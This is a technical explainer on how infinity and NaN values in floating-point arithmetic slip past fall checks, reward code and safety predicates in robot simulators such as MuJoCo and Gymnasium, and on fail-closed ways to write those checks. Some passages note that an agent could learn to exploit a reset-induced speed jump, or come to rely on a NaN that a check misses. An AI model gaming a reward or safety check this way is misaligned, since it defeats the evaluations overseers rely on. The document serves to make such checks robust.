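# How infinity and NaN defeat reward functions, termination checks and safety constraints in simulation

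## Infinity, NaN and the parts of a simulated task

Engineers train and test robots, vehicles and other controllers in simulation. One program computes how the machine would move, and further code decides whether it has fallen, how well it has done and whether it has broken a safety rule. Nearly all the quantities involved are floating-point numbers, the form in which computers approximate real numbers. Besides ordinary numbers, floating point has two special kinds of value. Infinity (inf) stands for a result too large to represent, or for a nonzero number divided by zero. NaN, "not a number", is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. Together they go by the name of non-finite values, and they can defeat a check whose author had only ordinary numbers in mind. In Python, a test for a fallen robot might look like this:

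```
height = float("nan")
fallen = height < 0.8       # False
if fallen: end_episode()    # never runs
```

The robot's height is no longer a number, but the comparison still returns "false". The code therefore treats the robot as still standing, and the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) continues without an error message.

### How a number becomes infinite or undefined

A floating-point number is stored as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is (−1)^sign × 2^exponent × 1.fraction, with the fraction in binary. In NVIDIA's example, −192 has a negative sign, an exponent of 7 and a last factor of 1.5, since 2^7 × 1.5 = 192. The size of the exponent field limits how large a number can get, and the size of the fraction field limits its precision. The 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and reaches about 3.4 × 10^38. The 64-bit format has 11 and reaches about 1.8 × 10^308.

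No physical quantity in a robotics task comes near these limits. Intermediate results and runaway errors can. In the 32-bit format a speed of 2 × 10^19 is representable but its square is not, so a kinetic-energy term overflows long before the speed itself does. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles at every step passes the 32-bit limit at the 128th doubling and the 64-bit limit at the 1024th. (How a physics step comes to produce such growth is the subject of the next section.)

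What happens at the limit depends on IEEE 754, the standard that IEEE (2019), the engineers' professional body, sets for floating-point arithmetic and that nearly all processors follow. A result beyond the largest finite value is an overflow, and under the default rounding it becomes infinity with the sign of the true result. A nonzero finite number divided by zero gives infinity as well. Where an operation has "no usefully definable result", the default is a quiet NaN, which later arithmetic passes along without a new alarm. The standard also has a signaling NaN, meant for such things as uninitialised variables, but ordinary arithmetic does not create it. The main operations that create a NaN out of ordinary numbers and infinities are:

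- inf − inf
- 0 × inf
- 0/0 and inf/inf
- the square root of a negative number

Infinity often turns into NaN soon after it appears. Suppose a program computes speed as the new position minus the old one, divided by the time step. In the step where the position overflows, the speed is infinite. One step later, both positions are infinite, so the subtraction is inf − inf and the speed is NaN.

Calculations can also turn infinity into a finite number. Dividing 1 by infinity gives exactly 0, and GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, in the C library manual, gives the arctangent of infinity as π/2. If a warning signal is computed as 1/distance, an infinite distance therefore produces a harmless-looking 0, with no sign that the distance was infinite.

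NaN is more persistent than infinity. Any arithmetic on it gives NaN again, unless the answer would be the same for any number in its place. William Kahan, a principal designer of the standard, explains in *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754* (1997) that NaN to the power 0 should be 1, because every number to the power 0 is 1, but 0 × NaN has to stay NaN, because 0 × inf is undefined. So a programmer can't remove a non-finite term from a sum by giving it a weight of zero. Integers have neither infinity nor NaN, so converting either one to an integer is an invalid operation, and the resulting integer may look ordinary.

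### Why the program carries on

IEEE 754 handles all these events the same way by default. The operation returns its infinity or NaN, the hardware sets a status flag, and the program continues. The flag stays set until the program clears it. IBM's *Detecting and trapping floating-point exceptions* states that setting the flag is the only thing that happens unless programmers arrange for more, and that later results may not be what they expect.

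Some platforms offer less than this. NVIDIA's graphics processors, on which many simulators run, have no status flag for overflow and no support for trap handlers, the routines that would interrupt a program when an exception occurs. On these processors, the infinity is the only sign of an overflow. Software differs too. Stable-Baselines3's *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the guide to a reinforcement-learning library, notes that plain Python stops with an error on division by zero, while the numerical library NumPy prints a warning and continues. (The guide calls the result of 0/0 a signaling NaN; under the standard it is a quiet one.) A user can set NumPy to raise an error instead, but any warning or error still comes only when the NaN is created. Adding 1 to an existing NaN produces neither.

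The designers of IEEE 754 chose to let exceptional values propagate rather than halt the program. A 1990 newsgroup post, *Exceptions in IEEE 754 Arithmetic*, explains that aborting on every dangerous operation would be a bad idea, and that a program has no portable way to recover from an unnecessary interruption. The designers intended NaNs to spread to the final output if they mattered, and the system to report any flag still set at the end.

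Kahan uses numerical search to show how NaN can be useful. A root-finder looks for a point where a function equals zero by trying successive guesses, and at some of them the function has no value. If the program gets a NaN there instead of halting, it can move back towards an earlier guess and try again. Infinity can also let a computation continue. Kahan solves the equation dy/dt = t + y², starting from y(0) = 0, for the value at t = 10. The solution passes through infinity seven times before then, but with a suitable formula the computation still arrives near the right answer, about −7.53, even if one of the intermediate values is infinite.

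Both examples are strong, but they rely on somebody inspecting the result. Kahan considers division by zero safe as long as the program responds to any invalid-operation signal that follows, and he admits that "Deferred judgments are usually better judgments but not always, alas." Deferred judgment suits a simulated task poorly because decisions are made at every step, mostly by comparing two numbers, and the true-or-false result doesn't show that one of them was NaN.

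### The comparison rule

A comparison returns only true or false, so a NaN cannot propagate through it. Under IEEE 754, any two values have exactly one of four relations: less than, equal, greater than or unordered. A NaN is unordered with every value, including itself, so when either side is NaN, `<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=` and `==` are all false, and `!=` is true. Plus infinity is greater than every finite number, minus infinity is less than every finite number, and each equals itself.

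| Test | height = 0.5 | height = inf | height = −inf | height = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `height < 0.8` | true | false | true | false |
| `height <= 0.8` | true | false | true | false |
| `height > 0.8` | false | true | false | false |
| `height >= 0.8` | false | true | false | false |
| `height == 0.8` | false | false | false | false |
| `height != 0.8` | true | true | true | true |
| `not (height < 0.8)` | false | true | false | true |
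| `height == height` | true | true | true | false |

The fall check from the beginning, `height < 0.8`, catches a height of minus infinity. It misses plus infinity because that value is above the threshold, and it misses NaN because every ordering comparison with NaN is false.

For ordinary numbers, "not less than 0.8" and "at least 0.8" mean the same thing, but for NaN the first is true and the second is false. The wording of a check can therefore decide whether an invalid state passes (see the section on termination checks). According to a note in the IEEE floating-point standard, NOT (X < Y) is not equivalent to X ≥ Y, and the four ordering operators should raise the invalid-operation flag when an operand is NaN, to warn of code whose programmers overlooked this difference. The tests `==` and `!=` raise no flag on a quiet NaN.

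The last row of the table shows the traditional test for NaN, the only value that does not equal itself. A compiler can break this test, and Kahan complained in 1997 of compilers that "optimized" `x == x` to true. The standard also requires explicit tests, isNaN and isFinite, and isFinite is more useful here because it is false for both NaN and infinity.

### The parts of a simulated task

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how predictive models of an environment can lead to unsafe decisions, sets out the usual formal parts of a task. At time t, the environment has a state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t. A transition process p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probabilities of the next state, and the step yields a reward r_t and a safety cost c_t.

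*Walker2D*, one of the standard tasks in the widely used Python library Gymnasium, shows what these symbols stand for. A two-legged figure has to walk forward in a vertical plane. The state consists of the positions and velocities of its body parts. The observation contains all of these numbers except the distance travelled, which leaves 17 numbers in 64-bit format. Each has a declared range from minus infinity to infinity, so the declaration sets no limit on a height or a speed. The action is a set of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. After each action, the simulator runs four physics steps of 0.002 seconds each. A value that doubled with every physics step would overflow the 64-bit format after about two simulated seconds.

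Once the physics has run, the task code computes the reward. At each time step, the walker earns 1 if it is "healthy", plus its forward speed, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. At one metre per second and full torque on every joint, the reward is 1 + 1 − 0.006 = 1.994.

Termination ends an episode because of the state reached. The walker's episode terminates if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, if its angle leaves the range from −1 to 1 radian, or if any state value is no longer finite. Truncation ends an episode for an outside reason, here a limit of 1000 time steps, or eight simulated seconds. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* uses a falling robot as its example of termination. The difference matters to learning algorithms because a robot that has fallen can earn no more reward, while one that runs out of time might have kept walking.

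The interface has no separate signal for an invalid state. In current versions, the `step` function returns an observation, a reward, terminated and truncated flags, and a dictionary of extra information. Before version 0.26, a single signal, `done`, covered every kind of ending. According to Gymnasium's *Env*, it could mean that the agent had solved the task, that time had run out or that "the physics simulation has entered an invalid state". Now that termination and truncation are separate, each task's author decides whether an invalid state counts as one, the other or neither.

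Safety requirements need a further part, the constraint predicate, which is a true-or-false test of whether a state satisfies a requirement. For example, it might test whether every joint is turning no faster than its rated speed, or whether a robot arm is at least half a metre from a person. None of the five return values is specifically for this result, so the author has to put it in the extra information or run a separate monitor. Like the fall check, a constraint predicate is usually one or more comparisons.

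The last part is the optimizer, which changes the agent's behaviour to raise its score, normally the sum of the rewards over an episode. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. It may also search over action sequences or body designs. In the basic setup, it uses only the numbers that the task code returns, so it treats a high score from faulty arithmetic the same as a high score from walking.

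### Why a fault in the simulator weakens a safety verdict

Testing on real machines is slow and failures there can injure people, so it makes sense to check safety in simulation first. Checking safety also requires a way to predict the consequences of a system's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model that describes how the environment responds to the system, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails. Without a world model, the verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, and cannot determine whether an output leads to someone being hurt.

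The predictor may be a physics simulator or a model learned from data. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for combining learning with proof, so that agents learn world models that can be formally analysed. In each case the verdict holds only for the model, so even a flawless proof can reach a conclusion that is false of the real machine.

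A state in which a robot's height is NaN corresponds to no situation in the world, yet a constraint predicate will still return true or false for it. A proof about the equations of motion doesn't rule out such states, because the equations are defined over real numbers, while the program computes them with floating-point numbers, which include infinity and NaN. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model to represent the domain in which it applies. For models grounded in physical law, it suggests a specification that also requires the system to stay inside that domain. In a floating-point simulation, the minimum such requirement is that every state value be finite.

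Optimization can produce such faults more often than chance would, so a large number of test runs can't be counted on to dilute them. Wang and colleagues warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. They add that when a model is used to evaluate an agent, the value of the evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test. A team that trains and certifies a policy in the same simulator, with the same checks, has very little of that independence. If the policy came to rely on a NaN that the fall check misses, the certification run will miss it too.

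## How a simulation blows up and what the simulator does next

A physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion, advances in small, fixed intervals called time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, computes the accelerations, and uses them to update the velocities and positions. A simple engine holds the forces constant during each step, although real forces change throughout it. Many blow-ups begin with this approximation.

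In a blow-up, simulated quantities grow without physical cause until they are absurdly large or non-finite. The growth often takes tens or hundreds of steps and passes through large finite values that an ordinary comparison can still catch. But a single undefined operation can also put a NaN, without warning, into a state that was normal one step earlier.

### A spring that gains energy

Take a 1 kg mass on a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. Someone pulls it 1 metre to the side and lets go. Without friction, it should swing between +1 and −1 metre about 16 times a second and never move faster than 100 m/s. The simplest way to simulate it is the explicit Euler method, which computes the new position and the new velocity from the old values alone. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the code is:

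```
a     = -10000 * x      # spring force divided by mass
x_new = x + 0.01 * v
v_new = v + 0.01 * a
```

At step 0 the acceleration is −10,000 m/s², so at step 1 the velocity is −100 m/s. The position is still 1 metre because the simulator updated it using the old velocity, which was zero, so the spring pulls at full strength for a second step. At step 2 the mass passes the centre at 200 m/s, twice its real top speed. At step 4 it comes to rest 4 metres out on the other side, and the cycle repeats from four times the original distance.

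The position and velocity at step n are

x(n) = 2^(n/2) cos(nπ/4) and v(n) = −100 × 2^(n/2) sin(nπ/4).

The swing grows by a factor of √2 per step, and the total energy, 5,000 joules at the start, doubles. Rounding error is not to blame, since exact arithmetic would give the same growth. In the 32-bit format, the run goes like this:

| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
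| 0 | 1 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 1.05 × 10^6 | 0 | −1.05 × 10^10 |
| 231 | 4.2 × 10^34 | 4.2 × 10^36 | −inf |
| 232 | 8.3 × 10^34 | −inf | −inf |
| 233 | −inf | −inf | inf |
| 234 | −inf | NaN | inf |
| 235 | NaN | NaN | NaN |

At step 231 the position is still well within the format's range, but multiplying it by 10,000 gives a result outside that range, and the acceleration becomes minus infinity. The velocity becomes minus infinity at step 232, and the position does at step 233. The spring is now stretched infinitely far the other way, so the acceleration becomes plus infinity. The program adds this to the velocity of minus infinity and gets NaN, which reaches the position at step 235.

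A threshold check would catch this long before the first infinity. A limit of 2 metres on the position would be exceeded at step 4. Even a limit of 10^10 would be exceeded by the acceleration at step 40, the velocity at step 54 and the position at step 68.

Unlucky timing could still hide the growth. The position is exactly zero at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 230. If a program ran four physics steps per action and first read the position at step 2, it would find the mass at the centre every time until step 234, while the speed climbed past 10^36 m/s. The energy, by contrast, doubles at every step. MuJoCo, the Google DeepMind physics engine on which Walker2D runs, can compute the total energy if the user turns this on, and the *Simulation* chapter of its guide notes that instability generally goes with rising energy. But rising energy is a clear sign of instability only in systems without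 motors, contacts or friction, since a robot's motors add energy legitimately. Energy also overflows early, here at step 116, because its formula involves squares.

The number format affects when the NaN appears, but not how fast the values grow. The acceleration overflows after 2.3 simulated seconds in 32-bit arithmetic and after 20 seconds, at step 2023, in 64-bit. A task with an eight-second limit would therefore reach NaN in 32-bit but end by truncation in 64-bit. The 64-bit result would still be meaningless, though finite, because by eight seconds the mass would be about 10^120 metres away.

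### The time step and the method

For any undamped spring, explicit Euler multiplies the swing at each step by √(1 + (hω)²), where h is the time step and ω = √(k/m) is the natural frequency for stiffness k and mass m. In the example, ω is 100 per second and hω is 1, so the factor is √2. The factor is above 1 for every step size, so a shorter step slows the growth but does not stop it. The swing still grows about 145-fold per simulated second with a step of 0.001 seconds, and by 65 per cent with a step of 0.0001 seconds.

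One small change to the code cures this particular case. Semi-implicit Euler, MuJoCo's default method, computes the new velocity first and uses it to update the position:

```
v_new = v + 0.01 * a
x_new = x + 0.01 * v_new
```

The positions are now 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, and then repeat. This is a crude approximation of a swinging mass, but the amplitude never grows. The method is stable while hω is below 2, which for this spring means a time step under 0.02 seconds. Beyond that limit it fails abruptly. With a time step of 0.03 seconds, the position grows nearly sevenfold at each step, and the 32-bit acceleration overflows at step 42.

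More careful methods do better but need more computation. DeepMind's *engine_forward_test.cc* (2021), a test file for MuJoCo, simulates an energy-conserving pendulum for 500 steps with three integrators. The test passes only if the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times per step, conserves energy best, followed by an implicit method and then the semi-implicit Euler method.

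A larger time step makes a simulation faster but less stable. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* calls the time step the most important setting for this trade-off and gives a default of 0.002 seconds. For optimization, which always benefits from running faster than real time, it recommends making the step "as large as possible". This is sensible when training needs millions of trials, but it puts runs close to the stability limit, and a policy in training will try movements that nobody tested when choosing the step.

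### Stiff contacts, light bodies and large forces

Since ω rises with stiffness and falls with mass, the condition on hω explains several of the usual causes. The *Simulation Stability Checklist* in the documentation for DART, another robotics engine, attributes velocities that "go to infinity" to a time step too large for the stiffness, badly chosen inertias or scales, and aggressive contacts. It recommends first shortening the time step, then reducing stiffness, adding damping and limiting the commanded forces. According to the checklist, these changes resolve most such complaints without work on the solver.

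A software controller that pushes a joint back towards a target angle in proportion to the error also acts as a spring, with its gain as the stiffness. If the controller computes its force outside the engine, the force is fixed for the whole step, as in the Euler example. DART therefore suggests giving the joint itself a spring stiffness instead of using a very high gain. The engine handles such a spring with implicit terms, which take account of the state at the end of the step, and the simulation tends to stay stable at longer steps.

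Contacts are often stiffer than anything else in the model, because a foot should hardly sink into the floor. MuJoCo models a contact with a virtual spring and damper. A safeguard called `refsafe`, which is on by default but can be turned off, keeps the spring and damper from responding too fast for the time step. If their time constant is less than twice the time step, the solver uses twice the time step instead. At the default time step, the minimum is 0.004 seconds.

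In a model with extreme mass ratios, the light body causes the instability. Suppose the same 10,000 N/m spring holds a one-gram fingertip instead of a one-kilogram mass. Its natural frequency is then about 3,160 radians per second, and semi-implicit Euler needs a step below 0.63 milliseconds, less than a third of MuJoCo's default. The heavy parts of the robot would be stable at the default, so the model may look sound until something touches the fingertip. Some robot description files contain moving bodies with no mass, used as dummy attachments for sensors. MuJoCo offers a minimum mass and inertia setting as a quick fix for such models.

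Damping removes energy and usually helps, but an explicit method can apply too much of it in one step. If a drag force is proportional to speed with coefficient c, each step multiplies the velocity by 1 − hc/m, where h is the step length and m is the mass. For a 1 kg body with c = 3,000 N·s/m and a step of 0.001 seconds, the factor is −2, so the body reverses direction and doubles its speed at every step. MuJoCo's default integrator avoids this for joint damping by treating it implicitly. It doesn't treat the viscosity of a surrounding fluid implicitly, and MuJoCo's documentation recommends joint damping or a different integrator when the only goal is a damped simulation.

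Deep interpenetration, in which two solid objects overlap, releases stored energy that no physical process supplied. Suppose a task places a 1 kg object 10 cm inside the floor, and the engine treats the contact as a plain spring with a stiffness of one million N/m. The force is 100,000 N. In one 0.002-second step, the object gains 200 m/s and moves 40 cm, out of the floor and into the air. The compressed spring held 5,000 joules, but the object leaves with 20,000. At that speed it can be up to 40 cm deep in the next obstacle before the engine detects the contact, and it would then leave that obstacle at 600 m/s.

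Randomised starting positions can create such overlaps, and the effects may be delayed. To save computing time, MuJoCo can put objects to sleep, meaning it stops simulating them until something disturbs them. A model can declare an object asleep from the start. According to MuJoCo, such an object may begin in a deep collision and will not move until woken, so the burst may come mid-episode, when the robot first touches it.

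A very large actuator force can blow up a simulation without a spring, because acceleration is force divided by mass. Limits on the control signal help, but they handle NaN differently from large numbers. DeepMind's test file uses two motors, one with no limit and one limited to the range −1 to 1. A control value of 10^11 raises a warning on the unlimited motor but not on the limited one, where the engine reduces the value to 1. A NaN raises the warning even on the limited motor. Whether a limit removes a NaN can depend on how the limit is coded. MuJoCo's *Globals*, a list of the engine's constants and macros, defines the maximum of a and b as "a if a > b, otherwise b". Because any > comparison with NaN is false, the maximum of NaN and 1 is 1, but the maximum of 1 and NaN is NaN.

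Finally, values can grow because the engine stops calculating contact forces too early. These forces must satisfy many conditions at once, and the engine finds them by repeated approximation. MuJoCo Warp, a version of the engine for NVIDIA graphics processors, lets users cut the number of rounds of approximation for speed, but too few may leave the solution inaccurate or the simulation unstable. The forces can then be wrong even when the time step is short enough.

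### NaN within a single step

The causes described so far can all start without an undefined operation. Other faults begin with one, and the state beforehand can be ordinary.

The simplest case is normalising a vector, which means dividing it by its own length to get a direction. A program may need the direction in which a foot is sliding, to apply friction the opposite way, or the direction of the line between the centres of two colliding spheres. If the foot is exactly at rest or the centres coincide, the length is zero and each component becomes 0/0, which is NaN. In 32-bit arithmetic, the division can also fail when the vector isn't zero. The square of 10^−23 is too small for the format and rounds to 0, so a vector with that single nonzero component has a computed length of 0. Dividing by it gives infinity in one component and NaN in the others. To catch both cases, a function has to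 compare the length with a small positive number before dividing, because testing whether the vector itself is zero would miss the second.

A singular matrix can also lead to division by zero. In a jointed robot, the acceleration of each part depends on the others, so the engine solves a system of equations Ma = f, where M is the mass matrix, a the accelerations and f the forces. M is singular if the equations don't determine a unique answer, as may happen when a moving part has no mass. Suppose two equations are both a₁ + a₂ = 1. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0 × a₂ = 0, and a program that divides to find a₂ gets 0/0, which is NaN. If the second equation is a₁ + a₂ = 2 instead, the program computes 1/0 and gets infinity. A nearly singular matrix produces very large finite accelerations, so the failure can look like gradual growth or a sudden NaN, depending on the last few digits.

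MuJoCo guards against such divisions by silently replacing a denominator smaller than 10^−15 with 10^−15 in almost all cases, according to MuJoCo. This turns 1/0 into 10^15, which is finite but far above the engine's limit for an acceleration. But it turns 0/0 into 0, which no later check would flag, so the simulation continues with an invented value.

A comparison can also hide a NaN inside the physics, before any task code runs. MuJoCo Warp's documentation shows how to define a custom shape, using a bowl as the example. The code computes the width of the rim as the square root of radius² − height², so the width is NaN if a user enters a height greater than the radius. The function then compares two products, one of which contains the width, to decide which formula to use. The comparison is false, so the function returns the distance to a complete spherical shell, which is an ordinary finite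 number. The simulation runs without raising an error, and a ball that should drop into the bowl would bounce off a closed surface.

Unless something discards it, a NaN in one joint usually spreads. The equations for a robot's joints are coupled, and contacts couple the robot to whatever it touches. MuJoCo groups interacting bodies into islands, which it can solve independently, so an object on the far side of the room may still behave normally while every joint of the robot is NaN. A safety check on that object's position would correctly pass, but it would not detect that the robot's state is invalid.

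### MuJoCo's checks and automatic reset

MuJoCo looks for trouble inside its main function, `mj_step`, which advances the simulation by one time step. MuJoCo gives the order of operations:

```
check positions
check velocities
compute forces and accelerations
check accelerations
advance velocities and positions
```

In MuJoCo 3.10, all three checks use the same limit, a maximum absolute value of 10^10. If a number exceeds this limit or is invalid, the engine automatically resets the simulation and continues.

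The limit is loose enough to allow a speed of 10^9 m/s, about three times the speed of light. If these checks ran on the explicit Euler example, they would do nothing until step 40. At step 39 the mass would be 524 km from its starting point and travelling at 52,000 km/s, and the task code would receive those numbers as a normal state. A limit this high can be used to detect a destroyed simulation, but not implausible robot motion. It is still useful because it stops growth while the values are small enough to square without overflow, even in the 32-bit format.

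The reset puts all positions back to the model's reference configuration and sets the other state and control variables, including the simulation clock, to zero. `mj_step` has no return value, so the calling program can't detect the reset from the call itself. If a task runs four physics steps per action and the simulation blows up in the second, the other two run from the reference pose, with motors off, before the task reads the state again.

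If the reference pose is upright, the robot then passes the fall check. The original NaN would have passed too, but the height after the reset is an ordinary number, so it also passes a test for finite values. The reset makes the position jump, however, and a task that computes speed from the change in position will record an enormous speed. A robot that was behind its starting point would be credited with a large forward movement, which an agent could learn to exploit.

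The reset also returns the simulation clock to zero. MuJoCo's introductory example of a simulation loop calls `mj_step` for as long as the time is under 10 seconds. If a model blows up after half a second and does so again after every reset, that loop never ends. A time limit in the task code fails the same way if it reads the simulation clock, but not if it counts its own calls. A program can detect the reset by checking whether the time has decreased, since the clock otherwise only moves forward.

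MuJoCo treats the event as a warning, meaning a suspicious problem that, unlike an error, doesn't end the program. By default, the engine prints the first warning of each type and writes it to a log file. It also keeps a counter for each type, with the index of the element involved. Every reset clears these counters, whether it is automatic or called by the task code to start an episode, so a total read at the end of training covers only the time since the last reset. The guide does not specify whether the counter still includes the warning that caused an automatic reset. Anyone relying on it would need to provoke a blow-up and read the counter in the version they use.

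These checks don't cover the whole engine. The function `mj_forward` computes the accelerations for a given state without advancing it and, according to MuJoCo's documentation, doesn't check values. Planning and optimization programs that call it directly to compare many nearby states have to test the results themselves. The three checks also cover only positions, velocities and accelerations, not other values such as sensor readings that a user's own function computes.

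The engine advances the state after its last check for bad values. With an Euler integrator this is fairly harmless, because a velocity below 10^10 plus 0.002 seconds of an acceleration below 10^10 is still finite. In that case a finiteness test in the task code, like the one in Walker2D, will rarely catch anything, because the engine has already replaced the bad values. The Runge-Kutta integrator, however, evaluates the whole dynamics several times within a step, mostly after the last check, so a NaN that arises in those later evaluations can remain in the state when `mj_step` finishes. If this happens in the last physics step of an action, the task code receives the NaN. If it happens in an earlier step, the next call to `mj_step` resets the simulation, and the task code receives a state from after the reset.

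The automatic reset is on by default, but users can turn it off with the `autoreset` flag. Invalid values then stay in the state, where the task code can find them. The default suits an interactive viewer, because the model reappears and the user can carry on. In a training or safety run, turning the reset off keeps a blow-up visible, but only if the task code tests for finite values. Without that test, the false healthy height produced by the reset is replaced by a NaN that passes the same comparison.

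### Engines that stop and engines that carry on

Other tools raise an error or halt. dm_control, Google DeepMind's Python library of control tasks, runs on MuJoCo but raises a physics error when the simulation becomes invalid, so the calling program has to handle the error or end. Simulink, the block-diagram simulator from MathWorks, halts when the derivative of a state is not finite. That rule would stop the explicit Euler spring in 64-bit arithmetic at step 2023, when the acceleration overflows. This response is firmer than MuJoCo's but comes much later, because the rule sets no limit on finite values.

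When training runs on graphics processors, one process can run thousands of simulations at once. The engine keeps many copies of the task, called worlds or environments, in shared arrays and advances them together, so stopping them all because one has failed would waste most of the work. Checking for a failure also takes time, because the computation has to wait while the result travels from the graphics processor to the main processor. For this reason, MuJoCo Warp's documentation advises against reading its status flags after every step and suggests checking them periodically, for instance when environments reset.

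MuJoCo Warp sets its "overflow" flags when a simulation produces more contacts or constraints than the user reserved memory for, so a flag of zero doesn't show that the numbers are finite. Exceeding the reserved memory causes undefined behaviour, which could itself destabilise the physics. Users can turn off the printed warnings, because printing from thousands of parallel worlds slows the simulation badly. Someone who does that and never reads the flags will see only the effects of the problem.

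MuJoCo Warp uses 32-bit numbers, where the standard engine uses 64-bit ones by default. MuJoCo's documentation gives this as a reason for differences between the two and asks users to report unexpected results, "including NaNs". The *FAQ & Troubleshooting* page for mjlab, a library that trains robot policies on MuJoCo Warp, describes a typical crash, in which the program stops because a standard deviation is not at least zero. An infinity or NaN in the physics state has entered the observations, passed through the policy network and produced an invalid standard deviation for the random choice of actions. The check catches a NaN because it requires the value to be at least zero, which is false for NaN, whereas a check that rejected values below zero would let it through. The run therefore ends, but in the learning code and with a message that doesn't mention the simulation.

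mjlab has tools to capture the states before a NaN and to end the affected episode, both of which the user has to enable. mjlab's *NaN Guard* looks for non-finite values in five arrays, one of which holds the accelerations from the previous step. The engine uses these as a starting guess for its next solution. The standard MuJoCo first compares that guess with an alternative, while MuJoCo Warp always takes it. A reset routine that repaired only positions and velocities could therefore leave a NaN behind, ready to enter the next step.

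| Setup | Detection | Response | What the task code receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, default settings | Position, velocity or acceleration invalid or above 10^10, tested in each `mj_step` | Automatic reset and a warning | The reference pose with the clock back near zero |
| MuJoCo, `autoreset` off | The same tests | No reset | The huge or non-finite values |
| MuJoCo 2.2.2, motor commands | Control value NaN, infinite or huge | A warning | A message with the number of the motor |
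| MuJoCo Warp under mjlab, default settings | mjlab's NaN detection is off | The simulation continues | Non-finite values, then possibly a crash in the policy network |

The same choice arises in other graphics-processor systems, including MJX, which runs MuJoCo physics through the numerical library JAX, and NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab. They may also leave a NaN in one environment while thousands of others run normally. A video of a few environments or an average over all of them is unlikely to show which one failed. Repeating the run may not reproduce the failure, because MuJoCo Warp doesn't give identical results each time on a graphics processor, and small differences can grow quickly in a system with contacts. To reproduce it, a developer can run the simulation on the main processor, where results are deterministic, or work from a saved state.

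The task code may also be reading values that are one step old. Engines store joint positions and velocities as the state and calculate everything else from them, such as torso height or hand speed. In mjlab, the termination and reward code runs before the library refreshes these derived quantities, so it uses values from the previous physics step. The delay is deliberate, to save computing time, and does little harm in normal operation because it is the same everywhere. But in the step where a joint position becomes NaN, the recorded torso height can still be the last good one. A finiteness test on the height would then miss the NaN, which only a test on the joint positions themselves would catch.

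## Checking termination and reset conditions

After each action, the task code checks whether the episode should continue, usually by comparing a few numbers with limits. A programmer can write the same limit in several ways that give the same result for every real number but can differ on NaN. Some also accept infinity.

Take a robot whose torso should stay between 0.8 and 2.0 metres above the floor, with z as the height:

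| Condition | z = 1.0 | z = 0.5 | z = inf | z = −inf | z = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fallen if `z < 0.8` | continues | ends | continues | ends | continues |
| fallen if `not (z >= 0.8)` | continues | ends | continues | ends | ends |
| healthy if `0.8 <= z <= 2.0` | continues | ends | ends | ends | ends |
| unhealthy if `z < 0.8 or z > 2.0` | continues | ends | ends | ends | continues |

The first two conditions give different results only for NaN, and so do the last two. A check is fail-open if it treats an invalid value as acceptable, and fail-closed if it treats it as a failure. A check can be fail-closed for one invalid value and fail-open for another. For example, `not (z >= 0.8)` treats NaN as a failure but accepts plus infinity.

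Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a termination check that tests for violations finds none and lets the episode continue. A check that tests for a healthy state fails on NaN and ends the episode. An episode should therefore continue only if a comparison that every healthy state satisfies is true. That comparison can't be `!=`, which is true for NaN, and it needs both an upper and a lower limit, because positive infinity passes a check such as `x >= 0.8`.

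Following the rule does not change the check's result for ordinary heights. Of the two forms that stop a NaN, `0.8 <= z <= 2.0` is safer to maintain, because a colleague might simplify `not (z >= 0.8)` to `z < 0.8`. The check would then let a NaN through, and tests with ordinary heights would not catch the error.

### Where, any, all and compound conditions

Code that runs thousands of environments at once can't branch with an ordinary `if` for each of them. It uses `where(condition, a, b)`, which gives a for the environments where the condition is true and b for the rest. A comparison with NaN is false, so b is the verdict for an invalid state:

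```
done = where(z < 0.8, 1, 0)     # NaN gives 0: continues
done = where(z >= 0.8, 0, 1)    # NaN gives 1: ends
```

Programmers often chain such expressions, using the result so far as b. If the result starts as "healthy" and each expression changes it only on finding a violation, a NaN leaves it as "healthy" throughout.

Many checks also combine several numbers into one verdict, such as the speeds of all the joints. Suppose the limit is 5 and one of three speeds is NaN. The table assumes a `max` that returns NaN if any input is NaN, as PyTorch's does:

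| Condition | Speeds 1, 2, NaN | Speeds 1, 9, NaN |
|---|---|---|
| ends if `any(v > 5)` | continues | ends |
| ends if `max(v) > 5` | continues | continues |
| healthy if `all(v <= 5)` | ends | ends |

With `any`, the check misses the NaN, but the speed of 9 still ends the episode. Taking the maximum first is worse, because the NaN replaces the 9 before the comparison and the check misses a real violation. The `all` form fails closed in both cases, but `all` of an empty list is true, so a check that selects no joints by mistake always passes.

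Rewriting `not any(v > 5)` as `all(v <= 5)` turns a check that fails open on NaN into one that fails closed, and the reverse rewrite undoes this. A programmer may make either change without expecting the behavior to differ.

Each part of a compound condition has to reject NaN in the variable it tests. The test `z >= 0.8 and not (tilt > 1)` rejects a NaN height but accepts a NaN tilt.

### Termination conditions in published tasks

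Published tasks differ in these ways. Gymnasium describes in words the termination rules for three walking or hopping robots, *Ant*, *Hopper* and *Humanoid* (all version 5). Rofunc, a robot-learning library, contains a copy of NVIDIA's humanoid task for Isaac Gym, with a 2018–2023 copyright notice. For the newer Isaac Lab, *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* (main branch, 2022–2025 copyright notice) contains the shared functions that developers combine to make a task's termination rules.

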